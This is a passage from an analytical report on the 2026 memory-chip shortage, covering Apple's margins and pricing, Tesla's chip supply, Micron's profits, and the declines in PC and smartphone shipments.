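| June 2026 | 47.5–48.5% | 50.1% | 48.1% |
| September 2026 | 47–48%, including about 1 point of refunds | 47.9% | 46.9% |
| December 2026 | 45–46% | | |

Cook had warned about the March quarter, but Apple's margin that quarter beat the top of its forecast, and revenue grew 17%. MarketBeat's *Apple Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* reported that on the next call, held April 30, managers described rising memory costs and forecast a lower margin for the June quarter. They also said that supply was limiting sales of the iPhone and, increasingly, of the Mac mini, Mac Studio and MacBook Neo. Weinbach's *Apple Q2 FY2026 Earnings Analysis* (2026) treated Mac supply and memory costs as separate constraints, as Cook had done in January but Bloomberg had not.

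Apple (2026) reported a gross margin of 50.1% for the June quarter, the highest of the year, but about two points of that came from tariff refunds, which had nothing to do with what it cost to make a phone that quarter. Without the refunds, the margin was 48.1%, close to the middle of Apple's guidance.

An analyst asked Parekh on July 30 how much of the decline in margin was due to memory and how much to exchange rates. Parekh said memory explained more than 100% of the fall from 49.3% in March to 48.1% in June, and more than 100% of the further fall to 46.5%, excluding refunds, that Apple forecast for September. The effect of memory was larger than the total decline because the older stock of memory, lower prices for other parts and a favorable mix of sales partly offset it. Exchange rates had made little difference.

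Parekh's answer gives a rough minimum for the increase in Apple's memory costs. The forecast margin fell by 2.8 points from March to September, and Apple's revenue guidance for the September quarter was about $112 billion. Memory was therefore expected to cost Apple at least $3 billion more that quarter than if it had stayed at the same share of revenue as in March.

The September quarter turned out slightly better than that forecast. Apple (2026) reported 47.9%, or about 46.9% without refunds, on revenue of $114.5 billion.

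Apple's margin varies with the seasons, so the fairest comparison is with the same quarter a year earlier. The margin was 47.2% in the September 2025 quarter, only 0.3 points above the September 2026 figure without refunds. Revenue had grown 12%, so up to that point the squeeze had only slowed the growth of Apple's gross profit, which rose by about 11%, from roughly $48 billion to $54 billion.

The forecast for the December 2026 quarter is considerably worse. A margin of 45–46% would be 2.2 to 3.2 points below the year before. The underlying decline may be larger, because tariffs cost Apple about $1.4 billion in the December 2025 quarter, nearly 1% of revenue, and it may be paying less this time.

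Snell (2026), in *He admit it!*, attributed the whole expected drop to memory prices. John Ternus, chief executive since September 1, told analysts on November 2 that Apple expected "even higher memory costs" in the December quarter and further increases after it. But the same article quotes Parekh as saying that two other changes would also affect the gross margin. Apple will start to record the cloud computing costs of its new Siri AI assistant as a cost of services, and it will put off recording part of the revenue from each device until later in the device's life. Memory is probably the biggest cause of the drop, but Snell doesn't give figures that separate its effect from Siri's.

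### Who pays for dearer memory

In January Cook would not speculate about price rises. In June Apple raised the prices of Macs and iPads, citing the memory shortage, which it called an "unprecedented challenge" for the industry (Associated Press, 2026). It had not yet raised iPhone prices. Cook defended the decision on the July 30 call, saying Apple had raised prices "reluctantly" in what he called "a hundred-year flood on the memory pricing".

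Eric Woodring of Morgan Stanley asked whether Apple set prices to protect its dollar profit on each product or its percentage margin. These goals can lead to quite different prices, as reported figures for Apple's memory costs show. In September, AppleInsider's *DRAM pricing will mean more iPhone price hikes in 2027* (2026) reported that Apple was paying $1.50 per gigabit of DRAM and had agreed to pay $2 in the new year. Apple did not announce these figures.

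Memory makers measure DRAM in gigabits, while phone makers use gigabytes, which are eight times larger. A phone with 12 gigabytes of DRAM has 96 gigabits, which would cost $144 at the old price and $192 at the new one. Assume the phone sells for $1,000 and costs $600 to make, including memory.

| | Cost to make | Price | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM at $1.50 per gigabit | $600 | $1,000 | $400 | 40% |
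| DRAM at $2, price unchanged | $648 | $1,000 | $352 | 35.2% |
| DRAM at $2, profit per phone protected | $648 | $1,048 | $400 | 38.2% |
| DRAM at $2, margin protected | $648 | $1,080 | $432 | 40% |

Apple would have to raise the price of each phone by the extra $48 to keep its profit in dollars, but by $80 to keep its margin at 40%, which is $32 more than the increase in its costs. A company that promises investors a steady percentage margin therefore has a reason to raise prices by more than its suppliers do.

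The best price depends on how many customers an increase would put off. Apple would earn more in total at $1,048 than at $1,000 unless it lost more than 12% of its buyers, and more at $1,080 than at $1,000 unless it lost more than about 18%. Cook told Woodring that Apple has no formula for this and considers units, revenue and margin together, over a longer period than one quarter.

The example also shows why it matters which margin Bloomberg meant. If Apple kept its price at $1,000, the margin on this phone would fall by 4.8 points. The iPhone made up about half of Apple's revenue in the September quarter. If every iPhone were like this one, the company-wide margin would therefore fall by only about 2.4 points, before counting the memory in Macs and iPads.

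It is still unclear how customers have reacted to the higher prices, because Apple doesn't publish unit sales. Cook said in July that it was too early to judge. In the September quarter, the first full one after the increase, Mac revenue grew 23.7% and iPad revenue fell 10.4%, according to figures Tsai (2026) collected in *Apple's Q4 2026 Results*. Higher prices inflate revenue, so the Mac figure alone proves little, although Ternus said Apple had never sold more Macs in a financial year. Parekh attributed the iPad's decline to a comparison with an unusually strong quarter the year before.

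Apple seems to have raised iPhone prices next, with the iPhone 18 range in September. A week after Apple presented the new phones, AppleInsider predicted "more" iPhone price rises for 2027. In November Snell wrote that Apple had raised prices "across the board" and was also accepting lower margins. Tom's Hardware was more cautious and mentioned increases on "some products".

Apple has few other ways to soften the effect. AppleInsider's *Apple's earnings was all about unprecedented memory costs* (2026) reported that Ternus made this point several times on the November call. The old stock is running down, and there is a limit to how much Apple can save on screens, cameras and other parts. If the reported price of $2 is correct, Apple's memory cost will rise by a third in the new year. That is far more than the 5–10% rise TrendForce expects across the market in the first quarter of 2027, which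 suggests Apple had been paying less than others and is now catching up.

### The $33 billion

After the November call, Tom's Hardware's *Apple faces unprecedented memory cost increases as RAM prices continue to surge* reported that Apple's "manufacturing bill" had climbed by $33 billion in a few months. Snell called the same figure "a lot of bill inflation". Apple had not spent $33 billion more on making its products, although both descriptions imply that it had.

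Apple's published results rule that out. In the September quarter, Apple had revenue of $114.5 billion and a gross margin of 47.9%, so everything it sold, including services, cost it about $60 billion, up from about $55 billion in the June quarter. Much of that increase of roughly $5 billion was the cost of selling more.

The $33 billion is an increase in Apple's purchase obligations, which are commitments to buy parts and manufacturing services. MacDailyNews' *Apple boosts manufacturing purchase obligations by $33 billion to secure memory supply* (2026) dated the increase to between Apple's third and fourth financial quarters, from late June to late September. Sean (2026), in *What Does Apple Do?*, put the total at $89.7 billion, so the commitments must have been about $57 billion three months earlier and grown by 58%.

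The $33 billion covers manufacturing commitments in general, not just memory. Ternus mentioned the increase while discussing memory, so memory probably accounts for a large part of it. The increase also doesn't measure how much prices rose, because a company that starts ordering memory two years ahead instead of one doubles its obligations even if the price of each chip stays the same. Apple may have agreed to pay more per chip, to buy more chips, to commit for longer, or some combination of these. Part of the increase may also be ordinary ordering for the holiday season.

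Large commitments make most sense for a buyer worried about running out. They make Apple more likely to get its chips, but may oblige it to keep paying high prices if market prices fall.

### When memory began to limit production

Apple was short of processors throughout 2026, which makes it hard to tell when it also became short of memory. Suppose a company wants to build 100 phones and has processors for 90 and memory for 95. It builds 90, and its managers can truthfully say that processors are the constraint. If the processor maker then delivers enough for all 100, the company can build only 95, and memory becomes the constraint even though the memory supply hasn't changed.

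Cook's statements through July fit the first stage of this example. On July 30 he said that the shortages in the June quarter had affected mainly the Mac and, to a lesser extent, the iPhone and iPad, and were still caused primarily by the supply of advanced processors. He called it "a demand forecast issue," since iPhone revenue had grown 22% and Mac revenue 29%, more than Apple had expected when it placed its orders.

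Apple expected the shortages to get much worse in the September quarter. It forecast revenue growth of 9–11%, down from 16%. Parekh attributed about 2.5 points of the slowdown to exchange rates and nearly all the rest to supply. That leaves about 3.5 points, or about $3.6 billion in sales, on top of whatever Apple had already lost to shortages in the June quarter. Apple's shares fell by as much as 8% in after-hours trading that evening, Oreskovic reported.

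Cook gave one hint on the same call that Apple was also concerned about the quantity of memory. He said that having more than three main suppliers of DRAM would help Apple "on the supply side" and might help on price. He added that Apple was "evaluating all options", but he did not say that a lack of memory had stopped Apple from building anything.

A week later, Tom's Hardware's *$1 billion of iPhone 18 Pro chips 'on the shelves awaiting packaging'* relayed a report that went further than Apple's own statements. Tim Culpan, a journalist who writes the newsletter Culpium, reported that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was holding about $1 billion worth of finished wafers for Apple's next iPhones because there was not enough DRAM to package with them. *Apple scrambles to secure DRAM* (Wang, 2026) gave the same figure and described Apple and its manufacturing partners as rushing to find mobile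 DRAM.

Such a holdup is possible because TSMC joins the new A20 Pro processor and its DRAM into a single unit during packaging, so it can't finish the processor first and add the memory later. Culpan reported that Apple gets most of its DRAM from Micron and smaller amounts from SK Hynix and Samsung. He also reported that the makers had sold their capacity through 2027, which would leave Apple few places to look for more.

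If the wafers held $50 worth of chips for each phone (an assumed figure), $1 billion would be enough for 20 million phones. However, the report doesn't establish that Apple lost that many sales, or any. A company about to launch a phone needs a large stock of processors, so some of those wafers would have been waiting in August even in a normal year. Apple's iPhone revenue then grew 17.5% in the September quarter, slightly more than the "mid-teens" growth it had forecast. That is only partly reassuring, because the quarter ended on September 26, soon after the launch, and most sales of the new phones will come in the December quarter.

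By November the supply of processors had improved. Sabih Khan, Apple's chief operating officer, told analysts that TSMC's new two-nanometer process was producing chips for the latest iPhones and Macs, which relieved the pressure on older processes. Memory was still a problem, according to Snell's account of the call. This is the second stage of the example, in which one part becomes easier to get and the shortage of another begins to matter.

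According to Parekh's figures, the squeeze on Apple's margin had begun by the June quarter. Culpan reported that memory was already constraining production in early August, but coverage of Apple's own statements first mentions this constraint in November. Khan expected Macs and iPads to remain in short supply through the holiday quarter.

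## Production constraint: what Elon Musk said about Tesla's chips

Musk warned in January that he expected Tesla to need more chips in 2029 and 2030 than its suppliers could make. He told analysts that Tesla had enough logic chips and memory lined up until then. The DRAM shortage is not known to have cut Tesla's production in 2026, although the company said in July that the supply of electronic components would limit its growth.

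### The call of January 28

Musk brought up the factory while answering a shareholder who asked whether Tesla would be selling many of its chips to other companies by the end of the decade. He replied that Tesla would probably need them all, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). He thought chip production would limit Tesla's growth in three or four years, and he asked whether there would be enough logic chips and "enough memory, enough RAM for our volume".

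Musk said that even at maximum output, Samsung, TSMC and Micron would not make enough chips. To remove "the probable constraint in three or four years", he said, Tesla would have to build a very big fab in the United States for "logic, memory, and packaging". He also wanted the fab in case a geopolitical crisis stopped chips from arriving.

He then said, "I think maybe memory is an even bigger limiter than AI logic." He explained that Tesla had deals for logic chips from TSMC in Arizona and Samsung in Texas, but the United States had no advanced memory fab working at scale. He did not say memory was scarcer than logic worldwide.

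A second transcript, StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, matches the first on all these points. They differ on a joke about Idaho, Micron's home state, and its potato chips. In one version Musk says Micron needs to make computer chips too, and in the other he says "we don't really need to", so it would be unwise to rely much on a single word in either transcript.

### Dan Levy's question

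Dan Levy, an analyst at Barclays, asked whether Tesla was having trouble buying memory and how it would get through the next few years. He also asked whether Tesla could change what its cars do, as it had in 2021 when it ran short of microcontrollers, the small chips that run individual functions in a car.

Musk proposed judging an AI model by its "intelligence per gigabyte" and said Tesla's models were ahead of the rest of the world by a factor of ten or more. He then said Tesla had a solution for both logic and memory for "the next roughly three years", but that its suppliers would limit it after that. He called the matter existential because Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, is useless without an AI chip, whereas a car without one can at least have a steering wheel and pedals.

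He didn't say what the solution was, and he never answered the question about changing the cars.

Barchart's summary of Musk's answer was that memory-efficient models gave Tesla a three-year buffer. The efficiency and the three-year buffer are both in the transcript, but the link between them is weaker there. Musk said efficiency put Tesla in a good position to grow, then said Tesla had a solution for logic as well as memory. Efficient software can't supply a logic chip, so the solution must have included something else, most likely supply agreements.

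The efficiency claim is also hard to test. Musk compared Tesla's AI with large models such as Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI. A driving model doesn't need most of the information stored in a chatbot, so it should use far less memory whoever builds it. A comparison with another company's driving software would be more informative, but Musk didn't offer one.

Battery packs were the only shortage holding back Tesla's factories at the time, according to the call. Chief financial officer Vaibhav Taneja said they were still the company's biggest constraint worldwide.

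| | January 2026 | From about 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Battery packs | Biggest constraint on production | |
| Logic chips | Supply arranged | Not enough |
| Memory | Supply arranged | Not enough, and perhaps a tighter limit than logic |

### How the press retold it

Bloomberg's February article made the constraint Musk had forecast seem closer. Mochizuki wrote that Tesla and other companies had signaled that the DRAM shortage "will constrain production". A reader would naturally assume that Tesla was already dealing with the shortage, because the other companies in the article were, some by cutting that year's shipment targets. However, the future tense could also describe a constraint in 2029.

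The article also changed the cause Musk gave. Mochizuki blamed AI data centers for taking memory from everyone else, but Musk argued on the call that Tesla's own production would outgrow its suppliers. Bloomberg reported that he had made the same argument in November 2025, when he told shareholders he couldn't see "any other way" to get the volume of chips Tesla wanted. If TrendForce is right to expect DRAM prices to start falling in early 2028, the shortage of 2026 will have eased before Musk's constraint begins, and Tesla could still run short because of its own growth.

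The "memory fabrication plant" in Mochizuki's article would not have solved the problem Musk described, because Tesla would have remained just as dependent on TSMC and Samsung for its processors. The Star made the same mistake, and USC's *DRAM Deficit* made a similar one, reporting that Musk planned a plant that would combine memory with packaging.

Bloomberg's story of January 29 attributed the quotation about hitting "the chip wall" to a recent podcast with Peter Diamandis, founder of the X Prize Foundation. Mochizuki gave the quotation without saying where Musk had said it, and others guessed. Fintool (2026) wrongly placed it on the earnings call. Basenor's *Musk* turned it into a warning that Musk had reportedly given inside the company.

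In the podcast, too, Musk was talking about chips in general. He predicted that Tesla would hit the wall "if we don't do the fab". In Mochizuki's article, the same words directly follow a sentence about memory, so "the chip wall" reads as a name for the DRAM shortage.

### Where Tesla uses memory

Tesla's current self-driving computer, AI4, needs DRAM, as do the computers in its Optimus robots. Tesla also uses memory in data centers, where it trains its models on AI4 chips and Nvidia hardware. On the July call, Musk described another use, the "Megapod", a large box of AI4 computers and ordinary processors that Tesla could install at its charging stations.

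AI5, Tesla's next chip, had little to do with the company's memory needs in 2026. In July, Musk said AI5 would go into Optimus first and that he hoped it would be in production around mid-2027, according to AllMind's transcript (2026). He expected an improved AI4 at about the same time. He also thought it would eventually make sense to put newer computers into older cars, which would use memory without increasing the number of cars Tesla makes.

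Tesla's managers did not say in January how much memory a car or a robot contains. If we assume 16 gigabytes per car, the 464,391 vehicles Tesla built in the third quarter of 2026 would need about 7,400 terabytes of DRAM. That equals the HBM in roughly 550 of Nvidia's NVL72 cabinets, but the cars' memory would take only about a third as many wafers.

At the $1.50 per gigabit that Apple was reportedly paying in September, 16 gigabytes would cost $192. The whole quarter's supply would cost about $89 million, or 0.05% of the world's DRAM makers' revenue that quarter. Tesla's real bill is higher because cars contain other computers with their own memory, but it would have to be many times higher to matter much to a memory maker.

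By the same figures, expensive memory seems to hurt a carmaker less than a phone maker. If memory prices doubled again, the extra $192 would be about 0.5% of the price of a $40,000 car. For the $1,000 phone with 12 gigabytes in the earlier example, doubling the price of memory would add $144, more than 14% of the phone's price. But if a carmaker runs out of memory, a missing $192 part can hold up a $40,000 car, and the company then loses the profit on the entire vehicle.

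Training may use more memory than the cars do. 李 (2026) reported in *特斯拉 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 7.87 亿美元，同比下降 43%* that Tesla planned to have 400 megawatts of AI training capacity by the end of 2026. If half of that power ran NVL72 cabinets drawing 130 kilowatts each, there would be about 1,500 cabinets, holding some 20,000 terabytes of HBM. That is as much memory as 1.3 million cars would use at 16 gigabytes each. Tesla's real mix of hardware is different, but the comparison shows how quickly a training cluster's memory use can exceed that of a car factory's output. However, Nvidia's processors come with their HBM attached, so Nvidia has to find that memory and Tesla only has to get the processors.

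Most of the shortage Musk predicted would disappear if Tesla built far fewer Optimus robots than it aims to. Its long-term goal for its factory in Fremont, California, is a million robots a year, and in July Musk spoke of aiming for ten million a year of a later version built in Austin. Ten million robots would need more than five times as much DRAM as the cars Tesla now makes in a year if each robot had 16 gigabytes, and more than 20 times as much if each had 64.

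### Micron's allocation

Memory prices had roughly tripled between the start of the year and July, based on figures and a forecast that Fortune (2026) reported in May. Musk described them as "pretty insane" on the July 22 call while thanking Micron for a "very significant allocation on reasonable terms". An allocation is the share of supply that a memory maker assigns to a customer when it can't fill every order. Musk said Micron had had to make "very tough decisions" and had made room for Tesla "in the years to come". He gave no quantity, price or end date. Basenor also quotes him as saying he had "never seen memory chip prices spike this hard", but names no source beyond "multiple verified reports". Its handling of the chip wall remark is another reason to be wary.

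The Next Web's *Musk thanks Micron for chips, and builds a $55bn fab* called the allocation a "batch" of chips, which sounds like a single delivery, but Musk was talking about several years. It is unclear from Musk's remarks whether the agreement is part of the three-year solution he had mentioned to Levy, or whether Tesla needed it because the earlier arrangements were no longer enough.

The Next Web also cited Bloomberg data showing that neither Tesla nor SpaceX was among Micron's ten largest customers. It concluded that Tesla needed chips it "cannot reliably buy" from a supplier with more important customers. A small customer risks being supplied last, especially when cloud companies are signing long contracts with large prepayments. But Tesla may be outside the top ten simply because it buys little memory, and if its cars need as little as the estimate above suggests, Micron could supply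 all of them without taking much from anyone else.

If Tesla started making robots by the million, a memory allocation that comfortably covers two million cars a year would be far too small, and Tesla would then be competing with the cloud companies for memory. Musk said on the July call that without the Terafab, Tesla would not have enough AI chips to expand Optimus production, and that it had to solve memory, logic and packaging together. He had described the same three-part problem in January.

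### Production and costs during 2026

Taneja's account of what was limiting Tesla changed between the two calls. In January he named battery packs. In July he said the supply chain would limit production growth, and that this included "not just batteries, but also electronic components". He added that Tesla was securing deals with suppliers to remove the obstacles. Memory is an electronic component, but so are the power chips, sensors and circuit boards in a car, and Taneja didn't say which he meant. Musk thanked Micron later on the same call, so memory was plausibly one of the components, though Musk was describing memory that Tesla had managed to get.

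Tesla could probably have sold more cars than it made. Taneja said it had ended June with its largest backlog of orders since 2023. Tesla produced 451,758 vehicles and delivered 480,126 in the second quarter (Tesla, 2026). Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* that it delivered 486,532 in the third quarter, again more than it built. Over the six months Tesla delivered about 50,000 more vehicles than it produced, so it must have sold some from inventory. A company might do this because its factories can't keep up with orders or because it wants to clear excess inventory. The backlog makes the first explanation more likely, but it doesn't show which part was short.

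Tesla's third-quarter output was still 4% higher than a year earlier, 李 reported. If a lack of memory held Tesla back, it only slowed the growth of production.

Tesla's margins also show no obvious squeeze from memory costs. Its automotive margin, excluding regulatory credit sales, fell from 19.2% in the first quarter to 16.3% in the second. Taneja attributed the drop to warranty and tariff benefits that had raised the first-quarter figure and did not recur, and said the margin would otherwise have been about flat. He mentioned commodity prices and interest rates as rising costs but did not name memory. In the third quarter, the company's overall gross margin was 19.6%, up 1.6 points from a year earlier.

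Profit fell in both quarters for a different reason. Veiga (2026), in *Earnings at Musk's Tesla fall as spending on research cuts into profit*, reported that research spending had outweighed a sharp increase in car sales in the second quarter. In the third quarter, operating profit was down 56%, and Tesla again cited spending on AI and other research. Some of that money buys computers that use a lot of expensive memory, so the shortage may be costing Tesla more in its data centers than in its cars.

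## What the other companies warned of, and what followed

Most warnings from companies that buy memory proved right, and several were too mild. Makers shipped about a fifth fewer phones and PCs in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a steeper drop than in early forecasts for the whole year. Companies that sell memory had also warned of the shortage, and they profited greatly from it.

### Who the dozen were

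Mochizuki linked sixteen companies besides Tesla and Apple to a warning, a change of plan or a price rise, but he didn't list the dozen corporations that had supposedly signaled a limit on production. He took the Chinese phone makers' targets from Jiemian, a Chinese news outlet, and the console makers' plans from unnamed sources.

| Company | What it said or planned | When | Kind of warning | Source |
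|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | The shortage is "unprecedented" | January | Shortage | Executive |
| Lam Research | Demand up to 2030 will exceed anything seen before | February | Demand forecast | Chief executive |
| Samsung | Its products will cost more | Undated | Price rise | Company |
| Lenovo | The shortage will last at least through 2026 | February 12 | Shortage | Chief executive |
| Dell | Its products will cost more | Undated | Price rise | Company |
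| Xiaomi | Its products will cost more; lower shipment target | Undated | Price rise; lower output | Company; Jiemian |
| Oppo | Shipment forecast cut by up to 20% | Undated | Lower output | Jiemian |
| Transsion | Lower shipment target | Undated | Lower output | Jiemian |
| Cisco | Weak profit forecast, partly because of memory | Week of February 9 | Margin squeeze | Company |
| Arista | Memory will go to those who planned and can pay | February | Shortage and price rise | Chief executive |
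| Atea | The company is coping with disruption hour by hour | February | Shortage | Chief executive |
| Qualcomm | More fallout is coming | Undated | Lost sales | Company |
| Arm | More fallout is coming | Undated | Lost sales | Company |
| Sony | The next PlayStation may slip to 2028 or 2029 | February 16 | Delay | Unnamed people |
| Nintendo | The Switch 2 may cost more in 2026 | February 16 | Price rise | Unnamed people |
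| Falcon Northwest | A rush for stock drove memory prices up in January | Undated | Price rise | Chief executive |

Falcon Northwest, which builds custom PCs, is not a major corporation. Sony and Nintendo didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions, and Jiemian was the only source for Oppo and Transsion. That leaves eleven companies, which is close to a dozen. But in the remarks Mochizuki quoted or described, none of the eleven said it would make fewer products because it couldn't get enough DRAM. They mostly talked about prices, profits and how long the shortage would last. Bloomberg may have counted statements that it did not print. Based on the article, though, the claim about production fits only the three Chinese phone makers, and even they may have cut their targets because memory was expensive, not because they couldn't get it.

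### The companies that sell memory

Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of operations, called the memory crunch "unprecedented" in an interview just after the company broke ground on a $100 billion site near Syracuse, New York, according to Bloomberg Government's *Micron Says AI-Driven Memory Crunch Is ‘Unprecedented’* (2026).

Micron had already told investors on December 17, 2025 that it could not meet demand in any part of its market and that a lack of memory might reduce PC shipments in 2026. According to TechSpot, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said Micron could supply only "half to two-thirds" of what its key customers wanted.

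That is hard to reconcile with the 4% gap that GF Securities estimated for the whole DRAM market two months later. One reason may be that Mehrotra was talking only about key customers, whose data center plans were growing fastest. Another may be that customers who feared running short ordered more than they needed. For example, a PC maker that needs 300,000 chips might expect each of the three big memory makers to fill only two-thirds of any order. It would then order 150,000 from each and receive 100,000 from each. The PC maker would have all the chips it needs, but each memory maker could truthfully report filling only two-thirds of its order. So although Mehrotra's figure is good evidence that customers were anxious, it is a poor measure of how much memory was missing.

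He was right that the shortage would outlast 2026. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reported him saying in the fall that Micron could not see when supply and demand would return to balance. Micron's results over the same period show how much a seller could gain from the shortage.

| Micron's results | September–November 2025 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.6 billion | $54.2 billion |
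| Gross margin | 56.8% | 87% |
| Direct cost of what it sold | about $5.9 billion | about $7 billion |

Revenue rose by more than $40 billion while costs rose by only about $1 billion, so nearly all the extra revenue was gross profit. In February, Mochizuki expected Micron's revenue to "more than double" in the financial year, but it rose 3.6-fold.

Micron announced the end of its Crucial brand in early December 2025. Christopher Moore, a Micron marketing executive, later rejected the idea that the company was abandoning consumers. He pointed out that it still sold memory to companies such as Dell and Asus for use in laptops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron addresses Crucial exit backlash*.

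Moore was correct, but Micron's later results make his defense less comforting. The unit that serves phone and PC makers had an operating margin of 88% in the summer quarter, up from 29% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reported that the unit was also the only one at Micron to ship less memory that quarter. Consumers got less memory from Micron and paid far more for it. Shipments may have fallen because Micron moved chips to data center customers, or because phone and PC makers ordered less as their own sales fell.

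SK Hynix appears in Bloomberg's article only as a company that was doing well. Its sales had more than doubled in 2024, and Mochizuki expected them to double again in 2026. Samsung faced the shortage both as a maker of memory and as a buyer of it for its phones. Both companies benefited from the boom in DRAM revenue.

Lam Research sells chipmaking machines to memory makers. The forecast by its chief executive, Tim Archer, covers demand through the end of the decade, so nobody can check it yet. For Lam, it is closer to a sales prospect than a warning, because a memory shortage leads to orders for its machines. Micron, for example, has raised its spending plans for the 2027 financial year, mainly to open more factory space from late 2028.

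### Lenovo, Dell and HP

The largest PC makers anticipated the problem before Bloomberg's article. In November 2025 Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, told analysts that the company had never seen costs rise so fast. Lenovo's chief financial officer, Winston Cheng, said the company was holding about 50% more memory than usual. In February 2026 Lenovo's chief executive, Yang Yuanqing, correctly predicted that the shortage would last at least through the end of the year.

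HP, which Bloomberg's article doesn't mention, gave the most useful figure. On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, it disclosed that memory made up 35% of the cost of a PC's parts, up from 15–18% a quarter earlier. If the other parts cost the same as before, memory must have become 2.5 to 3 times as expensive, raising the total cost of parts by 26–31%. HP could not absorb that increase for long and warned investors to expect low operating margins.

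PC makers shipped 68.2 million machines in the second quarter, 4.9% fewer than a year earlier (Gibson, 2026, *PC shipments tank as memory crunch bites*). This was the first decline after nine quarters of growth. Their revenue still rose (Bonk, 2026, *PC shipments just fell for the first time in two years*), so the average PC must have sold for more.

PC shipments fell much more sharply in the third quarter. *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, put them at 62.7 million, down 20.1% from a year earlier. IDC had by then revised the second-quarter fall to 3.8%. According to Slashdot's *Q3 2026 Was Historically Bad For PC Shipments* (2026), PCMag called the 20.1% drop the worst third-quarter fall IDC had recorded and reported that shipments from Lenovo, Dell and HP had each fallen more than 20%.

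Part of that fall was a matter of timing. Shipments count the machines that makers send to shops and distributors, rather than the ones people buy. Makers and shops had stocked up early in the year before prices rose, which raised shipments in the first half and left less to ship in the third quarter. Combining the second and third quarters removes some of this distortion. By IDC's figures, makers shipped about 132 million PCs in those six months, down 12% from about 150 million a year earlier. That is still a serious fall, but much smaller than 20%.

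Large PC makers can negotiate better terms than small ones, but the top three still shipped 11.6 million fewer machines in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* reported. That was nearly three-quarters of the market's total decline of about 15.8 million. EconoTimes' *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead* (2026) gave a separate count that put the market at 57 million PCs, with Lenovo's shipments down 23% and the market down 21%. Lenovo's large stock of memory did not prevent this drop. It may have helped Lenovo build PCs early, which would have made the later fall look worse.

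### Why cheap phones suffered most

Counterpoint forecast that DRAM could go from 10% to 30% of a cheap phone's parts cost. This implies that the price of DRAM would more than triple, because more expensive memory also raises the phone's total parts cost.

An invented phone that sells for $150 shows the effect. Its parts cost $135, of which 10%, or $13.50, is DRAM. The other parts cost $121.50. If DRAM rises to 30% of the total and nothing else changes, that $121.50 must now be 70% of the total. The total is therefore $121.50 divided by 0.7, or about $174, and the DRAM costs about $52. Its price has risen 3.9 times. (A mere tripling would have taken its share to 25%.)

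| | Cost of parts | Price of phone | Left after parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | $135 | $150 | $15 |
| DRAM at 3.9 times the old price | $174 | $150 | −$24 |
| The same, with half as much DRAM in the phone | $148 | $150 | $2 |
| The same, with a higher price and all the DRAM | $174 | $189 | $15 |

The company starts losing money long before DRAM reaches 3.9 times its old price. At just over double the old price, the $15 is gone, and in practice that $15 also has to pay for assembly, shipping and advertising. If the company halves the memory, it barely breaks even and the phone is slower. To keep its $15, it would have to charge 26% more, and people who buy a $150 phone often can't afford one for $189.

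An expensive phone would stay profitable after the same price rise. The $1,000 phone in the earlier example contained $50 of DRAM and earned $480 in gross profit. If the DRAM became 3.9 times as expensive, the phone would cost $143 more to make, and its gross profit would fall to $337.

By October memory costs had risen about 350% in a year, to about 4.5 times their earlier level, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). If DRAM alone rose that much, the parts for the cheap phone would cost $182, and DRAM would make up a third of that cost. Counterpoint's figure of 30%, which sounded extreme in February, may have been slightly too low.

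### What happened to the phone makers

Three research firms gave similar estimates of the fall in phone shipments in the third quarter. IDC counted 255.3 million phones, down 22%, the largest fall it had recorded in any quarter. Omdia counted 254.7 million, down 20%. Counterpoint also estimated a 20% fall and said this was the weakest third quarter since 2012, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*.

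Makers' results varied widely around the average. These are Omdia's figures, from Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*; the figures for all other makers are calculated from the totals.

| Maker | Phones shipped, third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 57.8 million | −5% |
| Apple | 56.5 million | 0% |
| Xiaomi | 30.7 million | −29% |
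| Oppo, with realme and OnePlus | 23.4 million | −39% |
| Vivo | 19.3 million | −33% |
| All others | 67 million | about −26% |

Samsung and Apple's combined market share rose from about 37% to 45%, although neither sold more phones than the year before. Apple's figure was somewhat inflated because shops had stocked up on iPhones before an expected price rise.

#### Xiaomi and Samsung

Xiaomi and Samsung responded to higher memory prices in nearly opposite ways. Xiaomi shipped fewer cheap phones, and its average selling price rose almost 40% to 1,486 yuan, about $220. Moon (2026) reported in *Xiaomi shipments plunge 29% as Samsung holds lead amid memory crunch* that Xiaomi's smartphone revenue fell only 0.8%. The average price rose partly because Xiaomi charged more for its phones and partly because it was dropping its cheapest models.

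Xiaomi's gross margin on phones fell from 11.1% to 9.2%, but its phones sold for much more, so its gross profit per phone rose to about 137 yuan from about 118 yuan a year earlier. Its total gross profit on phones still fell by about 18%, because it sold 12.6 million fewer of them.

Samsung kept its price increases smaller in order to win customers, according to an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities whom Moon quoted. Its smartphone revenue rose 14%, which on 5% fewer phones means the average price went up by about 20%, half as much as Xiaomi's. But its mobile business went from an operating profit of about 3.6 trillion won to a loss of about 600 billion won. Spread over all the phones it shipped, that is a change from a profit of about $44 a phone to a loss of about $8. (The true figures per phone are somewhat different, because the business also sells tablets and watches.)

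Samsung could afford this because its memory business was doing so well. Xiaomi has no memory business to fall back on.

#### Oppo and Transsion

Jiemian reported that Oppo was cutting its forecast by as much as 20%, but that cut looks too small. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the cut was measured against Oppo's own full-year plan, while the 39% fall compares one quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Still, a 20% cut would have been enough only if Oppo's plans had been very ambitious or its first half strong.

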